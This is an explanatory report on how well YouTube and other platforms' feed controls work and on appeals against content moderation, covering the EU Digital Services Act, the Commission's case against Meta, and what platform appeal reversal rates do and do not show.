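For *'Nothing changed'*, Mozilla surveyed 2,757 people who had installed its browser extension. Of those who mentioned using YouTube's controls, 39.3% felt their recommendations had not changed at all, 27.6% felt they had changed, and 23.0% described a mixed result. Many of these volunteers probably installed the extension because YouTube's recommendations already annoyed them, so other users might be less critical.

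A control can have an effect that is too small to notice, as "Not interested" did in Mozilla's experiment. People also judge a control by what they wanted from it. One respondent wrote that music theory videos had fallen from half of their home page to about a sixth. That two-thirds drop was larger than most of the controls produced in the audit, but the respondent was still dismissing the videos that remained.

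Among people with mixed experiences, 23.7% (about 5% of everyone who mentioned the controls) said that unwanted videos disappeared and then gradually came back. The experiment found no sign that the buttons' effect faded on average, although it may have faded for some people. Some respondents blamed themselves for clicking on a clickbait video.

### One click or two

Mozilla also tested whether people would give more feedback if doing so were easier. YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, while Mozilla's "Stop Recommending" button took one and was always visible. People who saw the button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with about 37 for people who had only YouTube's controls.

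This difference was not statistically significant, because some volunteers gave far more feedback than others. When Mozilla looked only at people who had given feedback 50 times or fewer, the rate was 50 per 1,000 videos with the button and 23 without it, a significant difference. This restriction selects people by the behaviour the button was supposed to change, so the two groups may no longer be comparable. Still, the rate was about 2.2 times as high with the button in both analyses, which makes a real increase likely.

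The button didn't seem to put people off watching, either. Those who saw it watched slightly more videos, though the difference was not significant.

Facebook has seen similar variation between users. Tas and Wang (2015) explained in *A Better Understanding of "Hide"* that most people hid posts only occasionally, while a small group hid a great many. According to a Slate article cited in Business Insider's *Facebook had to change its newsfeed because some people were using it like email*, 5% of users did 85% of the hiding. Some of them hid almost every post they saw, including ones they had liked, to mark it as read. A platform that makes feedback easier will therefore get more of it, but still has to work out what each person means.

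### Can a control that does nothing make people happier?

In the control group of Mozilla's main experiment, the "Stop Recommending" button sent nothing to YouTube. A placebo effect may make people like their feed more after pressing a button that does nothing. If so, satisfaction with a feed control would be poor evidence that it works.

In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues studied feed controls with Twitter users through interviews and an online study. People browsed a feed with no setting, with a slider that filtered posts by popularity, or with an identical slider that showed posts at random. They were more satisfied when they had a slider, whether or not it worked, and the random slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the feed did not match their expectations, people often blamed themselves, even with the random slider. A company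 with a broken control might therefore receive few complaints about it.

A larger study found a much weaker effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) analysed responses from 762 people recruited through a random sample of American adults. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a working popularity slider, a random slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no setting. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, who saw their own feeds, also found only small effects.

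Part of the reason is that about 70% of the people who had a slider in the main experiment never touched it. Using the random slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and satisfaction rose slightly too. People chose whether to use the slider, so this comparison is weaker than the one between randomly assigned groups, though the researchers adjusted for several differences. Neither the swap button nor a shuffled feed without a setting made people noticeably more satisfied. This suggests the small benefit came from expecting the slider to help, rather than from clicking or seeing unexpected posts.

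The original random slider may also have been more useful than a true placebo. Vaccaro and colleagues showed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider brought up new ones. In the later study, people could keep scrolling, so they had less need for the slider. Hsu and colleagues think this could explain the gap, but they did not test this explanation.

Research on choice in general also gives reason to doubt a large placebo effect. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they wanted.

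So a fake control can please some people a little, but a platform could not count on it to satisfy most of them. Neither slider study shows whether the same is true of "see less" buttons, because a slider changes the feed at once, while a button's effect may be delayed or invisible. A delay could weaken the illusion of control or make it harder to disprove.

### The work of managing a feed

People who do want to shape their feeds often take on a lot of work that counts of button taps don't measure. Respondents to Mozilla's survey searched for topics they wanted YouTube to notice, opened separate accounts for certain videos, and logged out before watching anything that might affect their recommendations, as one person did for Super Bowl commercials. Some avoided videos they wanted to see because they feared YouTube would recommend too many similar ones.

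*Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of hate directed at disabled people, notes that most platforms' word filters follow fixed rules, so users may have to enter each word and its variations themselves. A disabled person who wants to block insults would then have to think of them and type them out.

Filters also make people worry about what they are missing. In *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave 24 people a simulated feed with a word filter, an on-off switch and two kinds of slider for toxic posts. Many were reluctant to choose strict settings because they might lose relevant posts, or because they wanted to hear other people out even when their posts were offensive.

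*Take the Power Back* (2026), a study of filtering hate speech on Instagram, recommends letting users review what a filter has caught and reverse its decisions. It also found that a single list of words for the whole platform did not meet people's needs. Letting users correct the filter and moving away from a single list would make filters more accurate, but would give users more to set up and check. Users who open a folder of filtered comments also have to read the abuse the filter was meant to hide.

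People disagree about whether users should have to filter out abuse themselves. In 2021 the chip maker Intel showed a tool called Bleep, which had sliders for how much misogyny, aggression and other abuse a player would hear in game voice chat. Jhaver and colleagues describe one critic who asked why the burden should fall on users, and a trans woman who welcomed the tool because she was tired of muting people one at a time. Both reactions make sense, since Bleep would have saved her some work, but she had to do it only because the games' own moderation had let the abuse through.

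It is easier to start building a whole feed than to keep working on it. *Bonsai* (2025) tested a system that turns a written description into a feed, and participants generally found the first step quick. Four participants then worked hard to improve their feeds and thought the effort worthwhile. Others stopped once their feed was good enough. Six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave up on it or had more success with a new one.

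*Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds* (2025) describes a conflict between making a control easy to understand and making it expressive enough to make a real difference. Sharing can ease this conflict. Popowski and colleagues describe how people on Bluesky can use tools such as Skyfeed and Graze to build a feed from topics, keywords and authors, which others can then use without building their own.

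### Do most people want to tune a feed?

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which draws on the experience of people who work at platforms, reports that on most platforms no more than a few percent of users use ranking controls. Social Media Today argues that many people would say they want to shape their Instagram feed but "won't use that function", because they expect the app to learn from what they do. Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told a critic in 2022 that Instagram considers both what people say and how they use the app, and that this gets "tricky when those two are in tension" (Fortune, 2022).

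Low use seems to reflect more than low interest, since making the controls easier to reach can increase use. Mozilla's button appears to have more than doubled the amount of feedback. One platform in the 2024 report increased participation by as much as ten times through better design, but the report doesn't give the starting figure, so the resulting share may still be small. In the 2025 slider study, about 30% of people used a slider within a minute when it was next to the feed. Among Twitter users looking at their own feeds, more than 60% did.

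Hsu and colleagues' earlier Facebook study supports the same conclusion. When the researchers showed 35 people their feed settings one by one, 33 changed at least one. The length of the page may also have mattered. All 13 people who saw an older notifications page changed something on it, compared with about 20% of those who saw a newer page with more settings.

These results probably overstate how much people would use the controls at home. Mozilla's volunteers had already installed a tool for complaining about recommendations, and the Facebook participants had a researcher sitting beside them. Even then, people left many settings alone, most often because they had no problem with them. The platforms are probably right that few people want to adjust a feed every day, but the evidence doesn't support assuming that everyone who never uses the controls is content. Some people don't know the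 controls exist, and others may think they are pointless. Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works* reports that notable shares of American users said ordinary people had little control over the feed, and that notable shares had never tried to influence it.

Instagram seems to accept that placement matters, since its June 2026 prototypes put topic controls in the feed itself (The Next Web, 2026).

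The figure of a few percent also excludes the most familiar way to tune a feed, choosing whom to follow. In the Facebook study, 86% of people had unfollowed at least one account, though such choices matter less in feeds that are now mostly recommendations.

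## How does an appeal work, and what does the law require?

An appeal usually starts with a message from the platform about something it has already done, whereas users have to find feed controls themselves. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for that message and for what the platform must do when the user objects. Elsewhere, users depend on national laws, which vary, or on whatever the platform chooses to offer.

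### From removal to appeal on Instagram

In an invented case based on the breast cancer posts that Meta removed in 2024, a woman in Belgium posts a photograph of her mastectomy scar on Instagram, with a caption about her recovery. Meta's software classifies the picture as adult nudity and removes it before anyone at the company has seen it.

The DSA allows a platform to remove a post before a person has checked it, since no article in the final text published by the Council of the EU requires that check. Article 14 does require Meta to describe its moderation tools in its terms, including automated decisions and human review. Meta must also enforce its rules proportionately and with regard to users' freedom of expression. But most of the specific protections apply after the decision.

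Meta then has to tell the woman what it did and why. If she appeals, a human reviewer should look at the post again, unless Meta is short of capacity. If the reviewer agrees that the exception for medical images applies, Meta restores the photograph. If not, Meta must give her its reasons and tell her where else she can take the case, such as an outside dispute body. She could also have gone to such a body or to a court without appealing to Meta first.

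### What the notice must contain

Under Article 17, the woman is entitled to a "clear and specific" statement of reasons, at the latest when the removal takes effect. It must include:

- what Meta did to the post and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long
- the facts Meta relied on, including, where relevant, whether it acted on a report
- whether software found the post or helped to decide the case
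- the law or the platform rule that Meta applied, and why it thinks the post breaks it
- how she can challenge the decision

Platforms must also give reasons when they suspend an account or stop a post from earning money. Article 17 also mentions demotion, but a user who doesn't know about a demotion is unlikely to ask for the reasons. Platforms don't have to send a statement of reasons to users whose contact details they lack, or explain why they removed deceptive bulk advertising.

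A message that only names the nudity rule would probably not satisfy Article 17, which also requires an explanation of why the post breaks the rule. The woman needs to know that Meta treated her photograph as ordinary nudity, so that she can answer that it shows a surgical scar. However, the explanation only has to be as precise as is "reasonably possible". If a classifier has produced only a probability that a picture contains nudity, a platform may argue that it has little more to tell her.

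Article 17 also does not require platforms to warn users before acting against them. Article 23 requires a warning only before a platform suspends people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, meaning content that a layperson could see was illegal without any analysis. If Meta suspends an account for another reason, the user may get the explanation just as they lose access.

### What the platform must do with a complaint

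Article 20 of the DSA requires platforms to run an appeals process, which it calls an internal complaint system. Small companies are exempt unless their platform is one of the very large ones. Users can complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after the platform informs them of its decision. YouTube's general instructions allow only 30 days to appeal a removed video.

The system must be easy to use and help people submit precise complaints backed by reasons. Recital 58, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, rules out formal requirements such as citing a legal provision.

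A platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay" if the complaint contains sufficient grounds to conclude that the post was neither illegal nor against the rules, or if it shows that the user's conduct didn't justify the penalty. Whether or not it reverses the decision, the platform must tell the user what it decided and why. Platforms must also publish how many complaints they receive, the median time they take to decide them and how many decisions they reverse. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) puts the number of reversed decisions at almost 50 million in two years.

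The biggest weakness in these rules is that Article 20 requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner but sets no deadline in days, while the outside dispute bodies normally have 90 days. A week's delay may not matter much for a holiday photograph, but a correct decision after a month may be nearly useless to a shop that takes its orders through Instagram, or to a campaign group in the last week before a vote.

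If someone frequently submits manifestly unfounded complaints, the platform must, after a warning, stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. It must assess each case individually, including how many unfounded complaints the person has made and what share of the total they represent. That should protect a creator who appeals often because software keeps making the same mistake, provided that the platform recognises the mistake.

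### When the person who reported a post complains

The complaint system is also open to people who reported something. Suppose a man in Ghent reports a post selling counterfeit medicine. Under Article 16, Meta must confirm that it received his report, then tell him what it decided and how he can challenge the decision. It must also tell him if it used automated means to process the report or decide on it. If Meta leaves the post up, he can complain under Article 20. According to recital 58, he can also complain if Meta acted but he thinks the action was inadequate.

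His rights are less clear if he reports the post for breaking Instagram's rules instead of the law. Recital 58 would let him complain about that decision too, but Article 16 guarantees a reply only to people who report illegal content. Under Article 20, the six months for complaining start when the platform informs the person of its decision under Article 16 or 17. If he never hears back, he may therefore have a right to complain but no clear date from which the six months run.

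Few people would guess that which reporting form they choose matters this much. A viewer who reports a video of a brutal fight probably knows that it is shocking but doesn't know whether showing it is illegal in Belgium.

### How much of the review must a person do?

Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms from basing those decisions "solely" on automated means. Software may still remove the post, sort complaints and recommend an answer, as long as it isn't the only basis for the final decision. The article doesn't specify how much staff must contribute to that decision.

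Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids decisions that rest on software alone. On the most permissive reading, software could decide each complaint while staff set its thresholds and check a sample. That would be supervision in the ordinary sense, but software alone would decide every complaint outside the sample. Recital 58 also counts against this reading because it calls for "human review where automated means are used". However, a recital helps to interpret an article but doesn't create a duty of its own, so there is still room to argue that "supervision" requires less than "review".

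The case is harder when a person approves every decision. In an invented example, a reviewer handles 400 complaints in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each. The screen shows the post and a recommendation to refuse the appeal, with 95% confidence, and the reviewer clicks "confirm". A person took part, but if they relied entirely on the recommendation, the decision was in effect still based only on automated means.

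A high rate of agreement doesn't settle whether this is happening, because a reviewer who accepts 399 out of 400 recommendations may have excellent software or may have stopped checking its recommendations. A regulator could find out by planting complaints with recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could also check whether reviewers see what the user wrote, whether they can read the language of the post, and whether their managers penalise them for disagreeing with the software.

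The most sensible reading is that a person must consider the post and the complaint, and must be free to reject the recommendation. Otherwise the requirement would add a step without making mistakes more likely to be caught. But Article 20 doesn't specify any of this, and platforms that handle millions of complaints have a strong financial reason to prefer a looser interpretation.

Users cannot easily find out which interpretation a platform has adopted. The original statement of reasons must disclose the use of automated means, but Article 20 does not require the same disclosure for the decision on the complaint. The woman in Belgium may therefore learn that software removed her photograph, but not how far software also decided her appeal.

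### The Commission's case against Meta

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms under the DSA, opened formal proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The subjects of the case included how people report illegal content and how they appeal.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (24 October 2025) announced that Facebook and Instagram appeared to break the rules on both. The company can examine the file and reply to the preliminary finding. Only a final decision can lead to a fine, of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

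The Commission objected to unnecessary steps, extra demands on users and deceptive design in the process for reporting content, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. It thought the design could be "confusing and dissuading" even for people trying to report child sexual abuse material or terrorist content, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*. Meta denied breaking the law.

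The finding on appeals was that users couldn't explain why they disagreed with a decision or supply evidence. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements") (Ströbele Romero, 2026) gives the example of someone who needs to prove that a Facebook page belongs to them but can't attach a document.

Article 20 requires a platform to reverse its decision when a complaint "contains sufficient grounds", but a complaint that consists of a single tap can't contain any. In practice, the user is only requesting a second look at the post. The platform may still notice its mistake during that review, but the user has no part in it.

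A senior EU official said the case was also about freedom of speech and "moderation that has gone too far". Simpler reporting on its own could easily lead to more removals, some of them wrong, and an appeal in which users can make their case helps counter that risk.

### What Meta has agreed to change

On 30 November 2026, the Commission accepted commitments from Meta and made them legally binding. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) lists the terms, which apply to users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU.

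| Part of the process | Before | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the tool for reporting illegal content | 11 to 20 clicks | Within two clicks |
| Details such as the web address and the user's name | Users had to supply unnecessary information | Meta fills in what it already knows for signed-in users |
| Reason for the report | A legal explanation | A choice of common categories, such as fraud or illegal goods |
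| Wording | Included prompts to consult a lawyer first | No emotionally manipulative language |
| Explaining an appeal | Not possible | A text box |
| Evidence for an appeal | Not possible | Up to three files |

Meta will also clearly separate reports of illegal content from reports that a post breaks Meta's rules. This could matter as much as the number of clicks, because only a report of illegal content triggers the full set of duties in Article 16. The man in Ghent would see that there are two kinds of report, but he would still have to work out which one fits.

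The commitment is to make the reporting tool accessible within two clicks. Some coverage describes this as reporting a post in two clicks, but a person who has reached the tool still has to pick a category and send the report. The change is still large, because the Commission had concluded that the old process was so long and demanding that many users would give up, according to Ströbele Romero.

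Meta has four months, until the end of March 2027, to make the changes, and the European Commission will monitor whether it complies, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Dutch case over chronological feeds suggests that checking compliance may be slow, because Meta introduced those changes in stages and showed different users different screens.

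The agreement spares Meta a possible fine on these points. It is the first time the Commission has accepted commitments from Meta under the DSA, though it accepted commitments in 2024 from TikTok, which withdrew its TikTok Lite app from the EU. A Commission spokesperson said the outcome was the kind of change in design and behaviour that the DSA is meant to achieve. That view is reasonable, because the binding commitment requires Meta to replace the old forms by a fixed date instead of fining it for having used them. But users still had to use those forms for more than two and a half years after the case began.

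The Commission also closed two parts of the investigation because it found the conditions for continuing them were not met. It told Ströbele Romero that the closure was not a finding that Meta complies with every rule on reporting content, and that it could open new proceedings.

On 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. One of its preliminary criticisms was that people who recognised a scam had no adequate tool for reporting it. The Commission suggests that Meta let users report suspected scam advertisements in bulk. A form that takes two clicks to reach helps with one advertisement, but it is little use to someone who sees the same fake investment offer from fifty accounts.

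### Why critics still worry about suspended accounts

The new text box and attachments should be most useful to people whose accounts Meta has suspended, because the decisive fact may be in a document Meta's reviewers can't otherwise see, such as a passport, a business registration or a police report about a hacked password. The evidence about a single post is often in the post itself, as it was in the captions about breast cancer.

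Ströbele Romero doubts that this will be enough. Her outlet, the German news site netzpolitik.org, had reported in October 2026 that wrongful suspensions on Facebook and Instagram were a large problem. She suggests that one cause may be Meta's use of automation in moderation and, apparently, in handling complaints. If so, a user could upload three convincing documents without any person reading them.

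Repro Uncensored, which tracks online censorship, had documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, including over 360 in EU countries, according to Martha Dimitratou, who runs it. Account holders described their attempts to get redress under the DSA as largely unsuccessful. The figures show that hundreds of people, many in the EU, felt they needed outside help. They aren't a measure of how common wrongful suspensions are, because people chose to contact the group, and those whose appeals succeeded had less reason to.

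Dimitratou wants Meta to disclose who will examine the new evidence and what part automation will play. She also wants the Commission to press for clear deadlines for lifting unlawful suspensions. Both demands address gaps in Article 20, which doesn't define the human role or set a time limit. The published commitments don't fill either gap. No proceedings on Meta's moderation or complaint routes are now open, so the Commission would have to start a new case to deal with the gaps.

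Article 12 also requires platforms to give EU users a point of contact they can reach "directly and rapidly", by means that don't rely solely on automated tools. Jasmine Ault, the woman in Toronto who says she could reach only chatbots, could invoke it if she lived in the EU. However, Article 12 doesn't guarantee a new decision, and the employee she reached might have no power to restore her account.

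### Appeal rights in the UK, Texas and India

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media services to run a complaints procedure that is transparent and easy to use, including by children. It covers people who report illegal content and people whose posts the platform removes as illegal. The Act gives users a right to complain about removals under a platform's own rules only on the largest services, which it places in "Category 1". The photograph of the mastectomy scar was legal, so a British user's right to appeal its removal would depend on whether Instagram is in Category 1. Ofcom, the regulator, enforces these duties but doesn't rule on individual complaints.

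A 2021 Texas law, HB 20, sets a fixed deadline for deciding appeals, which the DSA does not. When a platform with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States removes a post, it must tell the user why, allow an appeal and decide it within 14 business days. HB 20 also forbids platforms to moderate on the basis of viewpoint, and two trade associations challenged the law, arguing that it violated the companies' freedom of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court set aside a ruling in the law's favour and sent the case back to the lower courts, without deciding whether the notice and appeal rules were constitutional.

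In India, a user first complains to the platform's grievance officer and, if dissatisfied, has 30 days to appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee, whose members the central government appoints. Platforms must comply with the committee's orders, whereas the DSA's outside dispute bodies cannot bind a platform. The drawback is that government appointees also decide appeals over posts that criticise the government. The DSA bodies must be independent of both platforms and users, and they may have weaker powers because the final decision is left to the courts.

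| Law | Appeal against a removal under the platform's own rules | Deadline for the platform's answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU, DSA | Yes, except on small platforms | None in days |
| UK, Online Safety Act | On Category 1 services | None in days |
| Texas, HB 20 | Yes, on the largest platforms, if the law survives in court | 14 business days |

### Users without such a law

Where no law of this kind applies, a user mostly has to rely on the platform's own terms and its voluntary appeals process. YouTube, for example, says it sends appeals to a senior reviewer who wasn't involved in the original decision, which is clearer about the human role than Article 20. But a company can usually shorten the time limit, drop the human reviewer or abolish the appeal by revising its terms.

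Going to court is rarely a good alternative. In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech limits the government, not private companies, and a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from many lawsuits over what they remove. Elsewhere, a user may be able to sue for breach of contract, but platforms write terms that give them wide discretion, and a case can easily cost more than the account is worth.

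Facebook and Instagram users anywhere can also ask the Oversight Board to take their case, but it selects only a few. Users who can get publicity sometimes get a faster result. Meta has promised the Commission that it will provide the text box and the three attachments, but only for users in the EU, so Ault in Toronto would have no right to either. Meta could choose to offer them to everyone, since it will have to build them anyway.

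## How often do appeals succeed, and what does the rate show?

In two years of the DSA, users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems. The platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission, which presents the figure as a sign that the law has given users more power. This reversal rate shows that an appeal is often worth making, but not how many of the platforms' decisions are wrong. The rate ranges from 6% on X to 69% on LinkedIn.

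### Eight platforms compared

The platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 were the first to follow a common EU format. The Danish government study *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* ("A glossy picture of transparency"; Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, 2026) used them to compare eight platforms. The table gives its monthly averages for the EU. "Decisions" are those a platform made without a report from a user or an order from an authority.

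| Platform | Appeals a month | Reversed | Decisions a month | Appeals per 100 decisions | Median time to decide an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2,512,718 | 46% | 42.2 million | 6.0 | 1.9 hours |
| Instagram | 1,413,398 | 40% | 9.1 million | 15.5 | 12 minutes |
| Facebook | 1,082,032 | 30% | 28.0 million | 3.9 | 1.1 hours |
| X | 105,156 | 6% | 3.4 million | 3.1 | 104 hours |
| YouTube | 66,675 | 27% | 4.9 million | 1.4 | 4 hours |
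| Pinterest | 55,237 | 28% | 30.1 million | 0.2 | 7.3 hours |
| LinkedIn | 24,630 | 69% | 0.7 million | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| Snapchat | 21,321 | 12% | 3.2 million | 0.7 | 11 hours |

Together, the eight platforms received about 5.3 million appeals a month, nearly half of them on TikTok, and reversed their decisions in 40% of cases. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives almost the same rate (39.1% of 45.3 million appeals over the six months), based on a wider set of reports that includes online shops. That rate excludes Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

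X reversed 6% of all the appeals in its report, but 20.5% of those it decided. About 71% never led to a decision, which can happen when a user withdraws an appeal. The lower figure is probably more useful to someone wondering whether to appeal, since an appeal that ends without a decision changes nothing for them.

The ratios of appeals to decisions are rough. Platforms don't publish a total for all their moderation decisions, so the table compares all appeals with only some of the decisions users could appeal. Some of those appeals are against decisions made before July.

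Even the number of decisions is uncertain. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the platforms' reports with the EU's public database, where platforms must record each restriction. The two should match, but TikTok reported 259 million decisions taken on its own initiative under its own rules, while the database had 169 million. X reported 21 million such decisions, and the database had none. With the database's number, TikTok would have had about 9 appeals per 100 decisions instead of 6.

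A low number of appeals is hard to interpret. Pinterest users appealed about one decision in 500. They may have agreed with nearly all the decisions, but the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati points out that people also skip appeals when they don't know about a decision or when an unclear process discourages them.

### What counts as an appeal?

Reversal rates calculated from the same platform's reports can differ widely. For YouTube, Maynard gives 7.0 million complaints with a reversal rate of 9.6%, while the Danish figures amount to about 0.4 million complaints with a rate of 27%. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reports some of its ad data separately, so Maynard's total probably includes advertisers' appeals and the Danish one doesn't, which would explain the gap. If so, the 27% is the better guide for someone whose video was removed.

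Counting repeat appeals can also change the reversal rate. The blogging platform Tumblr lists them separately. For the second half of 2025, *Appeals by Reporters*, published by Tumblr's owner, Automattic, lists 3,488 successful appeals from users, 3,935 rejected ones and 865 duplicates. The reversal rate is 42% with the duplicates and 47% without them. For the first half of the year, Automattic reported 3,255 successes, 2,960 rejections and 1,441 duplicates, which gives 43% with the duplicates and 52% without them. Tumblr's reversal rate therefore stayed about the same during 2025 if duplicates are counted, but fell by about five percentage points if they are excluded.

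People who complain about the handling of their reports succeed much less often. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 1.9 million complaints from people who had reported a post, and it removed something in response to 9.8% of them, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Of 306,193 complaints about advertisements and other business content, 803 led to a removal, or about one in 380. The success rate for people whose own posts or accounts Facebook had restricted was 27%, and including all complaints about the handling of reports would lower the overall rate to 22%.

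Tumblr received 153 complaints of this kind in the second half of 2025 and classed 144 of them as invalid because they did not challenge an earlier decision. Many of the 144 were reports of something new, which suggests that users found the form confusing. Because so few complaints challenged an earlier decision, a reversal rate for this group is nearly meaningless.

### Posts, accounts and earnings on Facebook

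Facebook's report for early 2025 predates the common format, but it is more useful in one way, because it lists appeals next to the number of decisions of each type.

| What Facebook did | Decisions | Appealed | Reversed after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed a post | 23.8 million | 9.5% | 35% |
| Demoted a post | 10.2 million | 4.2% | 31% |
| Removed a Marketplace listing | 10.1 million | 1.4% | 8% |
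| Shut down an account | 108.7 million | 3.5% | 23% |
| Stopped a post from earning money | 0.9 million | 5.9% | 36% |
| Stopped a creator or publisher from earning money | 0.1 million | 4.7% | 17% |

The percentages are approximate, because some of the appeals and restorations concern decisions from an earlier period.

Few of Facebook's account closures led to an appeal, because 98% of them were for what Facebook calls "account integrity". Many of these were presumably fake accounts, whose operators have little reason to appeal. Users appealed about 40% of the 2.4 million closures made for other reasons, and 32% of those appeals succeeded. Altogether, Facebook restored more than 860,000 accounts in the EU after appeals in six months. By comparison, Repro Uncensored collected only 700 complaints across Europe in 2026.

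Success rates vary just as much by the reason for removal. When users appealed, Facebook restored 94% of posts removed for breaking its cybersecurity rules, but only 12% of those removed for hateful conduct. Users appealed only 2.6% of the cybersecurity removals, compared with 21% of those for hateful conduct, so Facebook reversed 2.5% of all removals in each category. The gap in success rates therefore doesn't show that its cybersecurity decisions were far worse.

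Automation may explain some of the variation. Software made 94% of the removals for nudity, and Facebook reversed 55% of those that users appealed. For bullying, the figures were 15% and 17%. But software made nearly all the spam removals too, and Facebook reversed only 27% of those that users appealed. The subject probably matters as well. A reviewer can easily see that a picture shows a surgical scar, whereas two careful people may disagree about whether a remark between acquaintances is bullying.

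### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Maynard calls the reversal rate the "closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate". But the reversal rate can differ widely from the actual error rate, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 500 of the removals are wrong, an error rate of 5%. People whose posts broke no rule are more likely to appeal, so suppose 40% of them do, compared with 4% of everyone else. That makes 200 justified appeals and 380 unjustified ones, or 580 in total. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they reverse 200 of the 580 decisions, or 34%. The other 300 wrong removals stand because nobody appealed them.

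With perfect review, the calculation is:

reversal rate = (e × w) ÷ (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

Here e is the error rate, w is the share of wrongly affected users who appeal, and r is the share of correctly affected users who appeal. Outsiders can't work out all three from a platform's reversal rate alone. The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate | Wrong removals that stand |
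|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 580 | 200 | 34% | 300 |
| Twice as many removals are wrong | 760 | 400 | 53% | 600 |
| Half as many unjustified appeals | 390 | 200 | 51% | 300 |
| A harder form halves all appeals | 290 | 100 | 34% | 400 |
| Reviewers miss half the mistakes | 580 | 100 | 17% | 400 |

The reversal rate is nearly the same whether mistakes double or unjustified appeals halve, although doubling the mistakes leaves twice as many people with a wrong removal. The harder appeal form is more troubling because it leaves 100 more wrong removals in place without changing the reversal rate.

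Platforms can also influence who appeals by suspending people who file too many unfounded complaints. Maynard counts 1.5 million such suspensions on YouTube in half a year. If those people would otherwise have kept filing hopeless appeals, suspending them raised YouTube's reversal rate without making its original decisions better or worse.

### Good appeals or careless first decisions?

A high reversal rate can be a sign that appeals work, since reviewers are evidently willing to overrule the first decision, or that the first decisions are careless. Both are probably partly true of Instagram, which reversed 40% of appealed decisions.

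The Commission's preliminary finding that users could not explain or support their appeals gives some support to the less flattering reading for Meta. Meta disputes the finding and, as Slaughter and May reports, pointed to changes it had already made. But if the Commission was right, the reviewers who reversed Meta's decisions usually had no new information from the user. They reached a different conclusion about the same post, so a more careful first review might have prevented many of the mistakes.

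TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. A platform working at that scale may deliberately accept some mistakes in order to remove posts quickly, and rely on appeals to correct some of them. This protects viewers from harmful videos sooner, but it leaves users to contest wrongful removals, and their posts stay down if they don't appeal.

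A low success rate is also hard to interpret. Snapchat's 12% could mean that its first decisions are accurate, that its users file many weak appeals, or that its reviewers tend to accept the software's decisions.

Several kinds of data would help separate these explanations:

- the error rate in a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody appealed
- a fresh review of a random sample of rejected appeals
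- appeals matched to the decisions they challenge, by type and language
- whether a person or software decided each appeal

A random sample of first decisions would show how often they are wrong, and a fresh review of rejected appeals would show how many mistakes remain after an appeal. Outside dispute bodies re-examine some rejected appeals, but only those that users choose to take further, so their results are also subject to selection bias. The common reports don't show whether people or software handle appeals.

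Meta has promised an appeal form with a text box and attachments, which will offer another test. If reviewers reverse many more decisions of the same type once the form is in use, they probably upheld some earlier ones because they lacked information. The comparison will be imperfect, though, because a better form may also change who appeals.

### What random samples show

Meta publishes the result of an audit of the first kind. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company samples content it has acted against and has people label each item again as breaking the rules or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Precision is the share of items that did break the rules, and the remaining share is the error rate among Meta's removals.

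The first worldwide precision figures, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), were above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. By the end of June 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled wrongful removals for a "very brief period" in late 2025.

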